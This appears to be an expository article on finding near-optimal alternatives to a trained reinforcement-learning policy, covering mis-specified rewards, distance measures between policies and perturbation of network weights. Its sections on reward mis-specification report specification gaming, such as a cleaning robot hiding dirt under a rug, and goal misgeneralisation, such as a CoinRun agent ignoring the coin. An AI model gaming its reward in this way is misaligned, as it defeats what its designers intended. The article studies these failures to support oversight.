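# Finding near-optimal alternatives to a trained policy and comparing them with the behaviour it adopted

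## Policies, near-optimal alternatives and mis-specified rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action under a rule its designers wrote. Training usually produces a single policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick actions from what it observes. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network. Most tasks allow other good policies, some of which score almost as well while behaving quite differently, but ordinary training does not reveal them. Researchers have developed several methods for finding these alternatives and comparing them with the policy that training produced. The comparison matters most when the reward omits something the designers care about, because two policies with nearly the same score can then differ greatly in how well they do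 what the designers want.

### Four routes to one delivery

For example, a delivery robot earns 100 points when it hands over a parcel and loses 1 point for every step. Four routes lead to the recipient.

| Route | Steps | Return under the written reward | Harm | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | breaks a vase | 70 |
| B | 11 | 89 | none | 89 |
| C | 13 | 87 | none | 87 |
| D | 12 | 88 | blocks a fire exit | 28 |

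The written reward has no term for the vase or the exit. If asked, the designers would have subtracted 20 for the vase and 60 for the exit. The last column includes these penalties to give the intended value, which is how good a policy is by what the designers want. Training produced A, which is the correct answer under the written reward.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the vase example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and so probably knocks over a vase in its path. They warned that such an agent might badly disrupt its surroundings for even a tiny advantage on the task, such as the one-step advantage here.

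Someone overseeing the robot sees A and its 90 points but has no table listing the other routes. Can that person find B, C and D, or at least some of them, and how do those routes compare with A in behaviour and score?

### Return, regret and the near-optimal set

Let J(π) stand for the return of a policy π, which is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average. (Many researchers count later rewards for less than earlier ones; the robot's reward has no such discount.) Let J* be the best achievable return. The regret of a policy is J* − J(π), so A has a regret of 0, B of 1, D of 2 and C of 3. The tolerance, ε, is the share of the best return that a policy may lose and still count as near-optimal. The near-optimal set is then

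N(ε) = { π : J(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · J* }

All four routes pass with a tolerance of 5 per cent, which gives a threshold of 85.5, but only A and B pass with a tolerance of 2 per cent, which raises it to 88.2. An alternative is any member of the set that behaves differently from the adopted policy. The formula applies only to positive returns. If the best return were −10, a tolerance of 10 per cent would put the threshold at −9, which no policy could reach.

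Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, impose the same condition, writing α for 1 − ε. Because J* is unknown in a rich environment, they first train a policy on the reward alone and use its return in place of J*. If that policy is mediocre, the threshold will be too low.

A further quantity helps to explain why the set is often large. The occupancy of a policy records how often, on average, it visits each state or takes each action in each state. Return is a linear function of occupancy, a fact on which Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, build their search method. Multiply the occupancy of every state–action pair by its reward, add up the products, and the result is the return:

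J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the average number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for doing so. (Zahavy and colleagues use frequencies instead of counts, which changes only the scale.) For route A, the sum is ten steps at −1 plus one delivery at 100. The sum is the same whichever squares those ten steps cross.

Because return is linear, the return of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their returns. Any mixture of near-optimal policies is therefore also near-optimal, and two different near-optimal policies are enough to produce infinitely many. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between A and D. Its return is 89, the same as B's, so the two are equal under the written reward, but its intended value is 49, compared with 89 for B.

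### Why many policies reach nearly the same return

Some near-optimal alternatives exist because a choice has no effect on the reward. In one experiment, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues rewarded a simulated two-legged figure for standing. Their method found policies that stood on both legs, on either leg with the other lifted forward or backward, with the legs spread, and while stamping. All of them scored high because the reward depended on height and hardly on posture.

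The number of equally good routes grows quickly with distance. On an open grid, ten shortest paths lead to a square three steps east and two steps north, and all ten have the same return. For a square twenty steps east and twenty steps north, there are about 138 billion. Slight detours like route B add policies that have a slightly lower return but are still in the near-optimal set.

A policy can also be near-optimal while behaving badly in states it rarely visits. Bad behaviour in a situation that comes up once in a thousand episodes lowers the average return very little, and behaviour in states the policy never reaches doesn't affect the return at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this for an agent that trains on many layouts, called levels, and two goals that call for different behaviour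 in only a share α of them. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy counts as near-optimal if its return is within a fixed amount ε of the best, rather than within a share of it as in the formula above. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing in the levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Whenever α ≤ ε, the near-optimal set therefore contains a policy with the wrong goal. That policy can do very badly if levels that separate the goals become common after training. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

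### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians met the same situation earlier with predictive models. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to one incident report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. It occurs when many different equations reach about the same minimum error on the same data. In his simplest example, an analyst wants the best regression on five of 30 candidate variables. Of the roughly 140,000 possible subsets, many generally come within 1 per cent of the lowest error, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

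Breiman treated the existence of many well-fitting models as a problem of interpretation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) does the same, focusing on the ambiguity over which of these models to interpret. Breiman proposed combining many good models into an ensemble, but many ensembles may fit equally well, so it may still be unclear which ensemble to interpret.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole set of good models for some model classes, including decision trees. She attributes the Rashomon effect largely to noise in the data and expects less of it in problems without noise. That explanation does not fully apply to policies. The delivery task has no noise, yet its four routes score within three points of each other because the return reduces a whole course of action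 to one number.

### Closeness in weights and closeness in behaviour

Breiman remarked that two models can have similar error but very different forms. For a neural-network policy, "form" can mean the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the behaviour they produce. Two policies can have different weights and behave alike, or have similar weights and behave differently.

Networks with very different weights can behave identically. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Training from different random starts can also produce networks that differ in their weights but behave the same. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks from different random seeds to imitate one expert taxi policy in a small simulated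 world. They then ran a model checker, a program that works out exactly which states a policy can reach and with what probability. On a task of five jobs, 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically, although they often differed in which inputs they relied on most. Five networks that had behaved identically at five jobs completed seven with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. This is one toy environment, and the networks copied an expert instead of learning from reward, but it shows that policies can behave identically on one task and differently on a longer one.

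Conversely, a tiny change in weights can greatly change the route. Suppose A and B share their first few squares, and the network rates the two directions almost equally at the fork. A small change to a few weights then sends the robot along B, and the vase isn't broken. The neighbourhood of the adopted policy, meaning the policies close to it, therefore depends on whether closeness is measured in weights or in behaviour, and a search of one neighbourhood can miss alternatives in the other.

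Gross and colleagues use the name Rashomon only for policies that behave the same but have different internals. They add that several optimal policies for one objective are typically different strategies that visit different states or take different actions. Routes A to D are different strategies in this sense.

### Rewards that leave something out

A mis-specified reward omits or misstates part of what its designers want. Most rewards outside games are probably mis-specified. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends treating the reward function as a proxy for the true objective, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the reward deliberately covers only reaching a goal, while a separate performance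 function also subtracts 5 or 10 points if the agent leaves a box where nobody can move it back. Intended value in the four-route example corresponds to that performance function.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts mistakes in reward design into three types. In misweighting, the reward covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity in place of the one that matters. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too narrow a domain. The robot's reward can be seen as an extreme case of misweighting, with zero weight on the vase and the exit.

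Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a small experiment in which two policies earn nearly equal return but differ greatly in how well they do the intended task. A cleaning robot works on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts loads of dirt that reach the bin. Osei wrote both policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt under a rug finished with a sensor score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0.0, while the one that carried dirt to the bin finished with 23.9 and 3.6. Because 20 cells are clean at the outset, only four points could be gained, so the difference in sensor score is 2.5 per cent rather than 0.4, which is still a narrow margin. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's signal, on a single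 fixed layout, and it delivered nothing to the bin.

### When the reward is right and the aim is wrong

A good reward can also produce a bad policy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted the agent to do. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, so it seems to have learned to go right.

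This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In new situations the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal, one that fitted the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training but produce different behaviour afterwards, much like two policies in the near-optimal set. Which setting training produces depends on the random starting weights and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

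The remedies differ. In the four-route example, more training does not help, because A is the best policy by the written reward. Someone has to correct the reward or choose another policy. Amodei and colleagues distinguish more generally between wrong objectives, which lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, and correct objectives that an agent learns badly. Suppose that the reward did subtract 20 for the vase, but that the vase always stood on a red mat in training and the robot learned to avoid red mats. It would score perfectly in training but break a vase that stood on a bare floor. More varied training would help here. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In two of the three maze environments studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training kept producing the wrong aim until about 10 per cent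 of levels distinguished the two goals; in the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

The distinction is likely to be less clear in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals, but they concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If a blocked fire exit rarely comes up in training, the robot is unlikely to learn about it, and the designers are just as unlikely to notice that their reward omits it.

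## Deciding what counts as near-optimal and what counts as different

Anyone looking for alternatives has to decide beforehand how much return a policy may give up and how to measure whether it behaves differently from the adopted one. On the delivery task, too tight a tolerance for lost return excludes the harmless route B, and a poorly chosen measure makes B look almost the same as A.

### How much return to give up

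The routes enter the near-optimal set one at a time as the tolerance grows.

| Tolerance | Lowest return allowed | Fixed routes admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1 | A |
| 2% | 88.2 | A, B |
| 3% | 87.3 | A, B, D |
| 4% | 86.4 | A, B, D, C |

As the tolerance widens, route D, which blocks the fire exit, counts as near-optimal before the harmless route C, because the tolerance depends only on the written reward. Designers can sensibly set the tolerance by asking how much reward they would give up to avoid a harm. If they would give up three points to save the vase, they need a tolerance of at least 3.4 per cent. With 1 per cent, they would wrongly conclude that A has no near-optimal alternative.

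The table lists only fixed routes. A robot that takes D, which blocks the exit, in 45 per cent of episodes and A in the rest has a return of exactly 89.1, so it passes at a 1 per cent tolerance. A tight tolerance limits how often a near-optimal policy can take a lower-return route, but doesn't rule that route out.

A tolerance expressed as a share of the return also depends on where the designers put zero. Suppose they added 1,000 points to the reward for every delivery. The differences between the routes would stay the same, but 1 per cent of 1,090 is 10.9 points, so all four routes would pass. An absolute tolerance, such as "within 2 points of the best", avoids this problem and works when returns are negative. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines its near-optimal set this way. An absolute tolerance has to change with the units,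 though. If every reward were multiplied by ten, a 2-point tolerance would admit only A. An absolute tolerance is easiest to judge when the points stand for something familiar, as they do for the robot, where two points are two extra steps.

The tolerance also needs a reference point, either the best return anyone has found or the adopted policy's own return. For A these are the same. If training had stopped at C, a 1 per cent tolerance measured from C's return would admit all four routes, while the same tolerance measured from the best known return would exclude C itself. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) use the best known return in *AutoQD*. They tested collections of policies for simulated walking robots on surfaces with altered friction, and counted a policy as successful if it kept 90 per cent (or, more leniently, 70 per cent) of the highest return that any method had reached on the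 normal surface. With that reference, finding a better policy can exclude policies that previously qualified. Someone deciding whether to replace the adopted policy may care more about its own return, since that is the return they would be risking.

### What noise adds to the cost

So far each route has had a fixed return. Suppose instead that pedestrians and slow lifts make the return vary between episodes, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for the number of observations needed to tell two averages apart:

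n = 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Here n is the number of episodes per policy, σ is the standard deviation, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the true average returns. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing average returns of 90 and 89 therefore takes about 1,570 episodes per policy, and halving the gap would quadruple that number. Distinguishing A from C, which are three points apart, takes about 175 episodes per policy.

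A simulator can run that many episodes, but a physical robot often can't. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. According to the formula, with 60 trials per policy and the same noise, the smallest gap we could reliably detect is about five points, which is wider than the whole range from A to C.

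Snyder and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed by checking the evidence after every pair of trials instead of fixing the number in advance. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and start a running total at 1. After each pair, they multiply the total by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the old one and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that they set from earlier results. If the total reaches 20, they stop and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. On data that included more than 4,500 real robot trials, the method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard tests of fixed size.

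These tests are designed to detect a difference, so a result that shows none does not establish that a policy is near-optimal. With ten noisy episodes, they would often fail to distinguish A from a policy ten points worse. Showing near-optimality instead requires assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, then rejecting that assumption. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* describes the standard procedure, which tests the difference against a margin on each side, fixed beforehand. Near-optimality requires only the test on the low side, because an alternative that scores better is welcome.

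The number of episodes needed rises steeply for policies near the edge of the set. With a margin of 2.7 points (3 per cent of 90), D's true gap of 2 points is only 0.7 points inside the margin, so confirming that D belongs takes roughly 2,500 episodes per policy.

All these figures are for two finished policies. Showing that one training method gives higher returns than another requires repeated training runs from different random seeds, and more episodes from a single trained network cannot replace those runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addresses how many runs are needed.

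### Weights and actions

The measure of difference that takes the least compute is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two networks' weights, which can be calculated without running any episodes. It measures how far a search has moved from the adopted network, but does not reliably show how much behaviour has changed. As noted earlier, networks can behave alike despite very different weights, or differently despite similar ones.

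Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, reject weight distance on these grounds, especially for networks with more weights than they need. One method they tested spreads a group of policies out in weight space, but those policies generally failed to solve simple navigation tasks. Masood and Doshi-Velez say optimisation difficulties may explain this, but argue that even if the search succeeded, the differences in weights would not correspond to any meaningful variety in behaviour.

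Another option is to give both networks the same states and record how often they choose different actions, or how far apart their action probabilities are. This also takes little compute, and it shows which decisions the policies differ on. But it can badly understate the consequences of those differences. Suppose A and B share their first three steps and diverge at the fourth square, and that B's network would follow A's path to the door if someone put the robot on that path beyond the fork. The two networks then disagree on only one of A's ten squares, but that disagreement decides whether the vase breaks.

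Small disagreements can also accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied policies that set insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The true reward reflected the patient's health, while the written reward prioritised saving money on insulin. One policy trained on the written reward acted much like a reasonable reference policy, typically giving slightly less insulin, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

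Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which had a true score of −72,600. Penalising differences in actions gave a best median score of −73,400, which was no improvement, while penalising differences in occupancy raised it to −47,600. The two kinds of distance coincide when the agent makes only one decision, as when a single chatbot reply is treated as one action.

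Action disagreement can also overstate how much two policies differ. Shihab and colleagues construct an environment with many side rooms, in which each policy has its own unusual action in one room. The policies disagree on these actions, but the actions change neither the reward nor where the agent goes next.

### Occupancies and successor features

Occupancy reflects where a policy's actions lead. The usual distance, which Shihab and colleagues adopt, is total variation. Scale both occupancies so that each adds up to 1, and then compute

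TV = ½ Σ | d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a) |

The distance is 0 when the occupancies match and 1 when they do not overlap. Each of route A's ten steps takes up a tenth of its time, and each of route B's eleven steps takes up an eleventh. If the routes share three steps, the overlap is 3/11 and the distance is 0.73, compared with an action disagreement of 0.10 for the same pair.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis say that occupancy completely characterises a policy's behaviour, because under standard assumptions each policy has a different occupancy. But Shihab and colleagues point out that occupancy contains no information about states the policy never reaches. Two policies that differ only in how they would act in a fire have the same occupancy if no fire breaks out during testing. A state that comes up once in a thousand episodes does affect occupancy, but so little that sampling noise can hide the effect.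 Total variation also treats all separate states as equally different, so two paths one centimetre apart may count as completely different.

Successor features give some control over that last problem. Describe each state and action by a list of numbers φ(s, a), called features, and average them over the policy's occupancy:

ψ(π) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

Zahavy and colleagues measure the difference between two policies as the distance between their vectors of successor features, ψ(π). If the features count steps, broken vases and blocked exits, and d counts visits per episode, route A has the vector (10, 1, 0), B has (11, 0, 0), C has (13, 0, 0) and D has (12, 0, 1). Without the last two features, the vectors would show only the lengths of the routes. Averaging can also hide differences. A robot that keeps to the middle of a corridor has the same average position as one that stays near the left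 wall in half its episodes and near the right wall in the others.

### Whole trajectories

Occupancy does not capture which events happened in the same episode. For example, a hospital policy may give one drug in the morning and another in the evening. Policy P tosses a coin for each patient and gives either both drugs or neither. Policy Q tosses a coin and gives exactly one of the two. If the recorded state is only the time of day, P and Q have identical occupancies, because both policies give each drug half the time. If the drugs are dangerous together, only P harms patients, and it harms half of them.

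Masood and Doshi-Velez avoid this by comparing trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in an episode. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. Its square is

MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are independent trajectories from one policy, and y and y′ are independent trajectories from the other. E is the average over many draws, and the kernel k measures how similar two trajectories are. The distance is large when each policy's trajectories resemble one another more than they resemble the other policy's. In the hospital example, suppose k is 1 when two patients receive the same treatment and 0 otherwise. Two patients under P receive the same treatment half the time, as do two under Q, but a patient under P never receives the same treatment as one under Q, so the squared distance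 is ½ − 0 + ½ = 1.

Masood and Doshi-Velez put the states and actions of each trajectory into one long vector and use a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. Someone must choose the kernel's width, since too narrow a kernel makes all trajectories look unrelated and too wide a kernel makes them all look alike. When two trajectories differ in length, the method drops the end of the longer one. Rare events also remain a problem, because if two policies are identical except for an accident in one episode per thousand, a Gaussian kernel gives an MMD of at most about 0.0014 on a scale that runs to 1.41.

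Their paper also gives an early argument for finding a set of near-optimal policies. A single large dose of a drug and several small ones may work equally well on average, but the better choice for a particular patient may depend on whether that patient will remember to take the small doses. If the reward omits this, a clinician who is shown both options can still take it into account.

Masood and Doshi-Velez tried the idea on records of 9,860 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure. Every half hour, a policy chose one of six levels of fluids and one of six levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), for 36 possible actions. The four policies they learned had estimated values of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians. One nearly always chose a low dose of vasopressor with a medium amount of fluid, while two others gave weight to medium and high doses of vasopressor.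 The estimated values were too close to separate the four policies, so the researchers proposed that clinicians review them.

The policies were never used to treat patients, and their values were estimated by reweighting old records, so the 0.04-point advantage over clinicians deserves little trust. The researchers also couldn't simulate new trajectories for MMD, so they compared how probable the recorded trajectories were under each policy. They illustrated the differences in treatment with a single patient's stay. The task does show the intended use of such a set, which is to give an expert a few options of similar estimated value to choose between.

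### Behaviour descriptors

People can rarely interpret a distance between trajectories directly. A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy does, such as the foot-contact pattern of a walking robot (*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, 2026). Two policies count as different if their descriptors differ. Researchers keep the list short partly because archives divide each number into ranges and store one policy per combination of ranges. With ten ranges per number, two numbers give 100 combinations and six give a million.

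A hand-chosen descriptor is easy to read and can pick out exactly the behaviour its designer had in mind. Foot contacts, for example, separate walking from hopping, but they don't record whether the robot's arms hit a bystander. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar limitation in language models, where a search guided by hand-designed descriptors produced answers that differed mostly in presentation and little in strategy.

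Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's method, AutoQD, derives descriptors automatically. It turns each state and action that a policy visits into a long vector by passing it through many randomly chosen cosine waves, then averages these vectors over the policy's episodes, giving less weight to later steps. The distance between two policies' averages approximates the MMD between their occupancies, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that large errors become exponentially less likely with more episodes and waves. AutoQD then reduces each average to a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. High-return policies count for more in this step, which AutoQD repeats as the search finds new policies.

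The researchers tested AutoQD on six simulated control tasks and scored the results with descriptors designed by experts. The score increases with both the number of behaviours a collection covers and their returns. AutoQD had the highest average score on all six tasks, beating even a search that used the expert descriptors directly. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored about twice as high as that search.

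The descriptors AutoQD found were not always useful, though. On a running task, it collected many distinct but slow ways of sliding forward with subtle joint movements. On a two-legged walker, it overemphasized the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. These failures matter for safety because the reduction keeps whatever varies most among the policies found so far. A broken vase affects few of the states and actions in an episode, so the reduction could easily discard it.

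*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) also automates the choice of descriptor, using a language model to write it as code. The model is prompted to identify four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to write functions that extract information at those moments. People can read the descriptor and check it for omissions, which is harder with AutoQD's averages of cosine waves.

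### Networks that behave identically until the task changes

The taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues shows how much a behavioural measure can miss even when it is exact. Test episodes could not have proved that two networks behaved identically, because new passengers appeared at random places. The model checker instead started from the taxi's initial state, looked up the network's action, and recorded every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeated this for each new state until none remained. This produced a map called a Markov chain for each network, and two policies behave identically on the task if their chains match. The 100 networks fell into ten groups, the largest containing 82. To compare the networks' internals, the researchers measured how strongly a small change in each input affected the output.

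The five networks that diverged at seven jobs had already begun to differ at six, which only three of them always finished. Only one had any chance of finishing eight jobs, with a probability of 23 per cent, and none could finish nine, although an optimal policy could finish all ten. A majority vote among the five always completed seven jobs and never eight. However, when the researchers allowed any action that at least one of the five would choose, some sequence of those actions always completed ten.

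Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences showed up once the task changed. They don't show that the ranking of inputs predicts which network will fail. A simpler explanation is probably that the networks were trained on a five-job task and had to extrapolate beyond it. Either way, the distance between these networks would be zero under occupancy, MMD and any descriptor computed from the five-job episodes. Measuring action disagreement could have revealed the problem, because an evaluator can give a network states it has never visited, such as a taxi starting its eighth job.

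### Start from the harms

Before choosing a measure, the people overseeing a policy should list the harms that concern them and check that the measure registers each one. For the delivery robot, they can record one run that breaks the vase and one that does not, and compute the distance between them. They also need the distance between two batches of runs from the same policy, which shows how much distance noise alone produces. If the first distance isn't clearly larger than the second, they need another measure.

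A measure can also capture differences that are irrelevant to the harm. Routes A and B differ in length by one step, and B and C differ by two. Judged by length, the two harmless routes, B and C, are therefore more different than A and B, even though A breaks the vase and B doesn't. The number of broken vases differs by 1 between A and B and by 0 between B and C. In the diabetes simulator, the harm lies in the patient's glucose level, so a measure based only on doses is a poor choice. If the concern is how a policy will act in a longer or altered task, the comparison has to include states from that task.

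A harm that designers can name is easier to include in a measure of difference than in the reward, because the reward requires a weight for the harm relative to everything else, while the measure only requires a way to detect it. For example, the robot's designers can count blocked exits without first deciding whether to deduct 60 points or 600 for each one.

Measures of specific harms don't help find harms nobody has thought of. To look for those, it makes sense to also run a broad measure, such as MMD between trajectories, and have a person watch the near-optimal policies that are furthest from the adopted one by that measure.

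## Measuring return around a trained control policy

Once an overseer has a tolerance and a measure of difference, they can start looking for alternatives close to the adopted policy. The method that needs the least compute is to change the network's weights slightly, run the changed network and record what it does.

### Perturb, run and record

An experimenter can copy the policy's weights, add a small random number to each, run some episodes, and record the return and the behaviour. The experimenter then goes back to the original weights and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. A variant replaces the noise with one further training step on a randomly drawn batch of experience, which shows where training might have gone next.

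The individual results matter more than their average. Suppose that, of 1,000 perturbed delivery robots, 900 follow route A, 60 follow route B and 40 stall until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a return of −100. The average return is 82.3, below the threshold of 85.5 for a 5 per cent tolerance, even though 96 per cent of the robots are near-optimal. A count of broken vases would also show that 60 robots spared the vase, while the returns alone would give little sign of it because route B's 89 is so close to route A's 90.

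Variation between episodes adds to the spread in the neighbours' average returns. With the standard deviation of 10 points assumed earlier and 25 episodes per neighbour, these averages would have a standard deviation of 2 points even if all 1,000 networks behaved identically. Repeated batches of episodes from the unperturbed policy again provide the baseline.

### How much noise to add

Every neighbour acts like the adopted policy when the noise is too small, and nearly all of them fail when it is too large. It makes sense to try a range of noise sizes, doubling each time, and to record at each size the share of neighbours that stay near-optimal and how much their behaviour differs from the adopted policy's.

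Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, summarise such a series in one number, the neighbourhood width. This is the noise size at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task. They count a task as solved if the return is at least halfway from that of an untrained network to the best method's average. An overseer with a 5 per cent tolerance would apply a much stricter test and get a smaller width. (The local learning coefficient, or LLC, captures a related property: how fast the volume of nearby low-regret weights shrinks as the allowed regret shrinks.)

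The size of a training update is another guide. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) sometimes used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 per weight as a stand-in for an update. That matches the learning rate of two of their three training algorithms, and their optimiser typically moves each weight by about the learning rate or less per update.

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight, though, can make two policies that behave identically appear to have very different neighbourhoods. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all the weights and biases feeding a layer of these units by ten, and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But noise of a fixed size is then ten times smaller relative to the weights and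 biases feeding the layer, and ten times larger relative to the weights leading out of it.

Nisioti and colleagues therefore scale the noise by layer:

W′ = W + ρ ‖W‖ u

Here W is the vector of weights in one layer, ‖W‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of squares), u is a random vector of length 1, and ρ is the noise size. With ρ = 0.1, the change is a tenth as long as W. The rescaling trick also works on a single unit, so *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) scales the noise separately for the weights feeding each unit.

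### Cliffs in the reward surface

Sullivan and colleagues used this scaling to plot how return varies around trained policies in 27 standard environments. They trained the policies with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each plot shows the return on a grid of points spanned by two random directions. Simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, had broad areas of high return. Games with rare rewards had flat areas, noisy spikes or both. In three of those games, the plots showed that training had missed peaks near the trained policy, although even the policies at those peaks performed poorly.

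The researchers then measured return along the policy gradient, the direction that training updates are meant to follow. In almost every environment they occasionally found cliffs, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. To test whether cliffs affect training, they briefly continued training from 12 checkpoints that faced a cliff and 12 that did not. In one setting, A2C, an older algorithm, lost 7.0 per cent of its return at the cliff checkpoints and gained 4.4 per cent at the others, while PPO changed by no more than 0.2 per cent at either group. The researchers deliberately tried settings that would carry an update as far as the cliff, so the experiment shows that cliffs can harm training but not how often they do.

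Sullivan and colleagues found that return often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions, which suggests that testing with random noise could miss a sharp drop in return. However, Nisioti and colleagues found that the neighbourhood of policies trained with PPO was as narrow along PPO's own updates as in random directions. The two studies used different tasks and scaled their steps differently, and Sullivan and colleagues concede that their scaling could exaggerate the contrast. An overseer can test both kinds of change to avoid relying on either result.

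### Equal returns in different neighbourhoods

Rahn and colleagues looked more closely at what happens after a single update. They call the mapping from weights to return, R(θ), the return landscape. They measured it with deterministic policies in a deterministic simulator, always from the same starting state, so one episode gives the exact return and all the variation comes from the weights. The post-update return is

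R(u(θ, X))

where u is the training algorithm's update and X is the random batch of data that it uses. Drawing many batches gives the post-update return distribution.

The study examined 600 policies for a simulated four-legged "ant": ten checkpoints from each of 20 training runs per algorithm, using TD3, SAC and PPO. It made 1,000 separate one-step updates to every policy and ran each updated policy for 1,000 time steps. It did the same for other simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah".

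To describe the bad outcomes, they defined a left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y))

Y is the post-update return and its mode is the most common value. The LTP is therefore the share of updates that leave the policy with less than half its usual return. (The formula assumes returns are not negative. Without that condition, the 40 stalled delivery robots would give an LTP of 4 per cent.)

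Policies with the same average return had very different distributions of return after an update. Some policies' returns barely changed, while others lost more than half their usual return after as many as 10 per cent of updates. The difference was sometimes visible in how the robots moved. Of two hopper policies with similar returns, one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and many updates made it fail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very stable.

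Rahn and colleagues also compared successful and failing policies from the same neighbourhood. Both usually collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing policy made a sudden misstep. The walker's episode then ended, while the half-cheetah got stuck and only sometimes recovered. A small change in weights had therefore disrupted the gait at one moment and left most of it intact.

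A low LTP is not by itself a sign of safe behaviour, because the LTP also depends on how a network encodes that behaviour. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate existing TD3 policies. The average post-update returns of copies and originals correlated strongly, at 0.97 or more on three tasks and 0.75 on the hopper. Their LTPs correlated at 0.98 on the half-cheetah but only 0.22 on the walker. A copy can therefore perform much like the original but be far more or less fragile when its weights change.

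Stable policies can lie close to fragile ones. Rahn and colleagues modified TD3 to check each proposed update by sampling the returns that would follow one more update. They rejected the proposed update if the average of the worst tenth of these returns was too far below the same average for the current policy. Over only 40 gradient steps, this reduced the left-tail probability (LTP) more than ordinary TD3 did.

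### Later work on neighbourhoods

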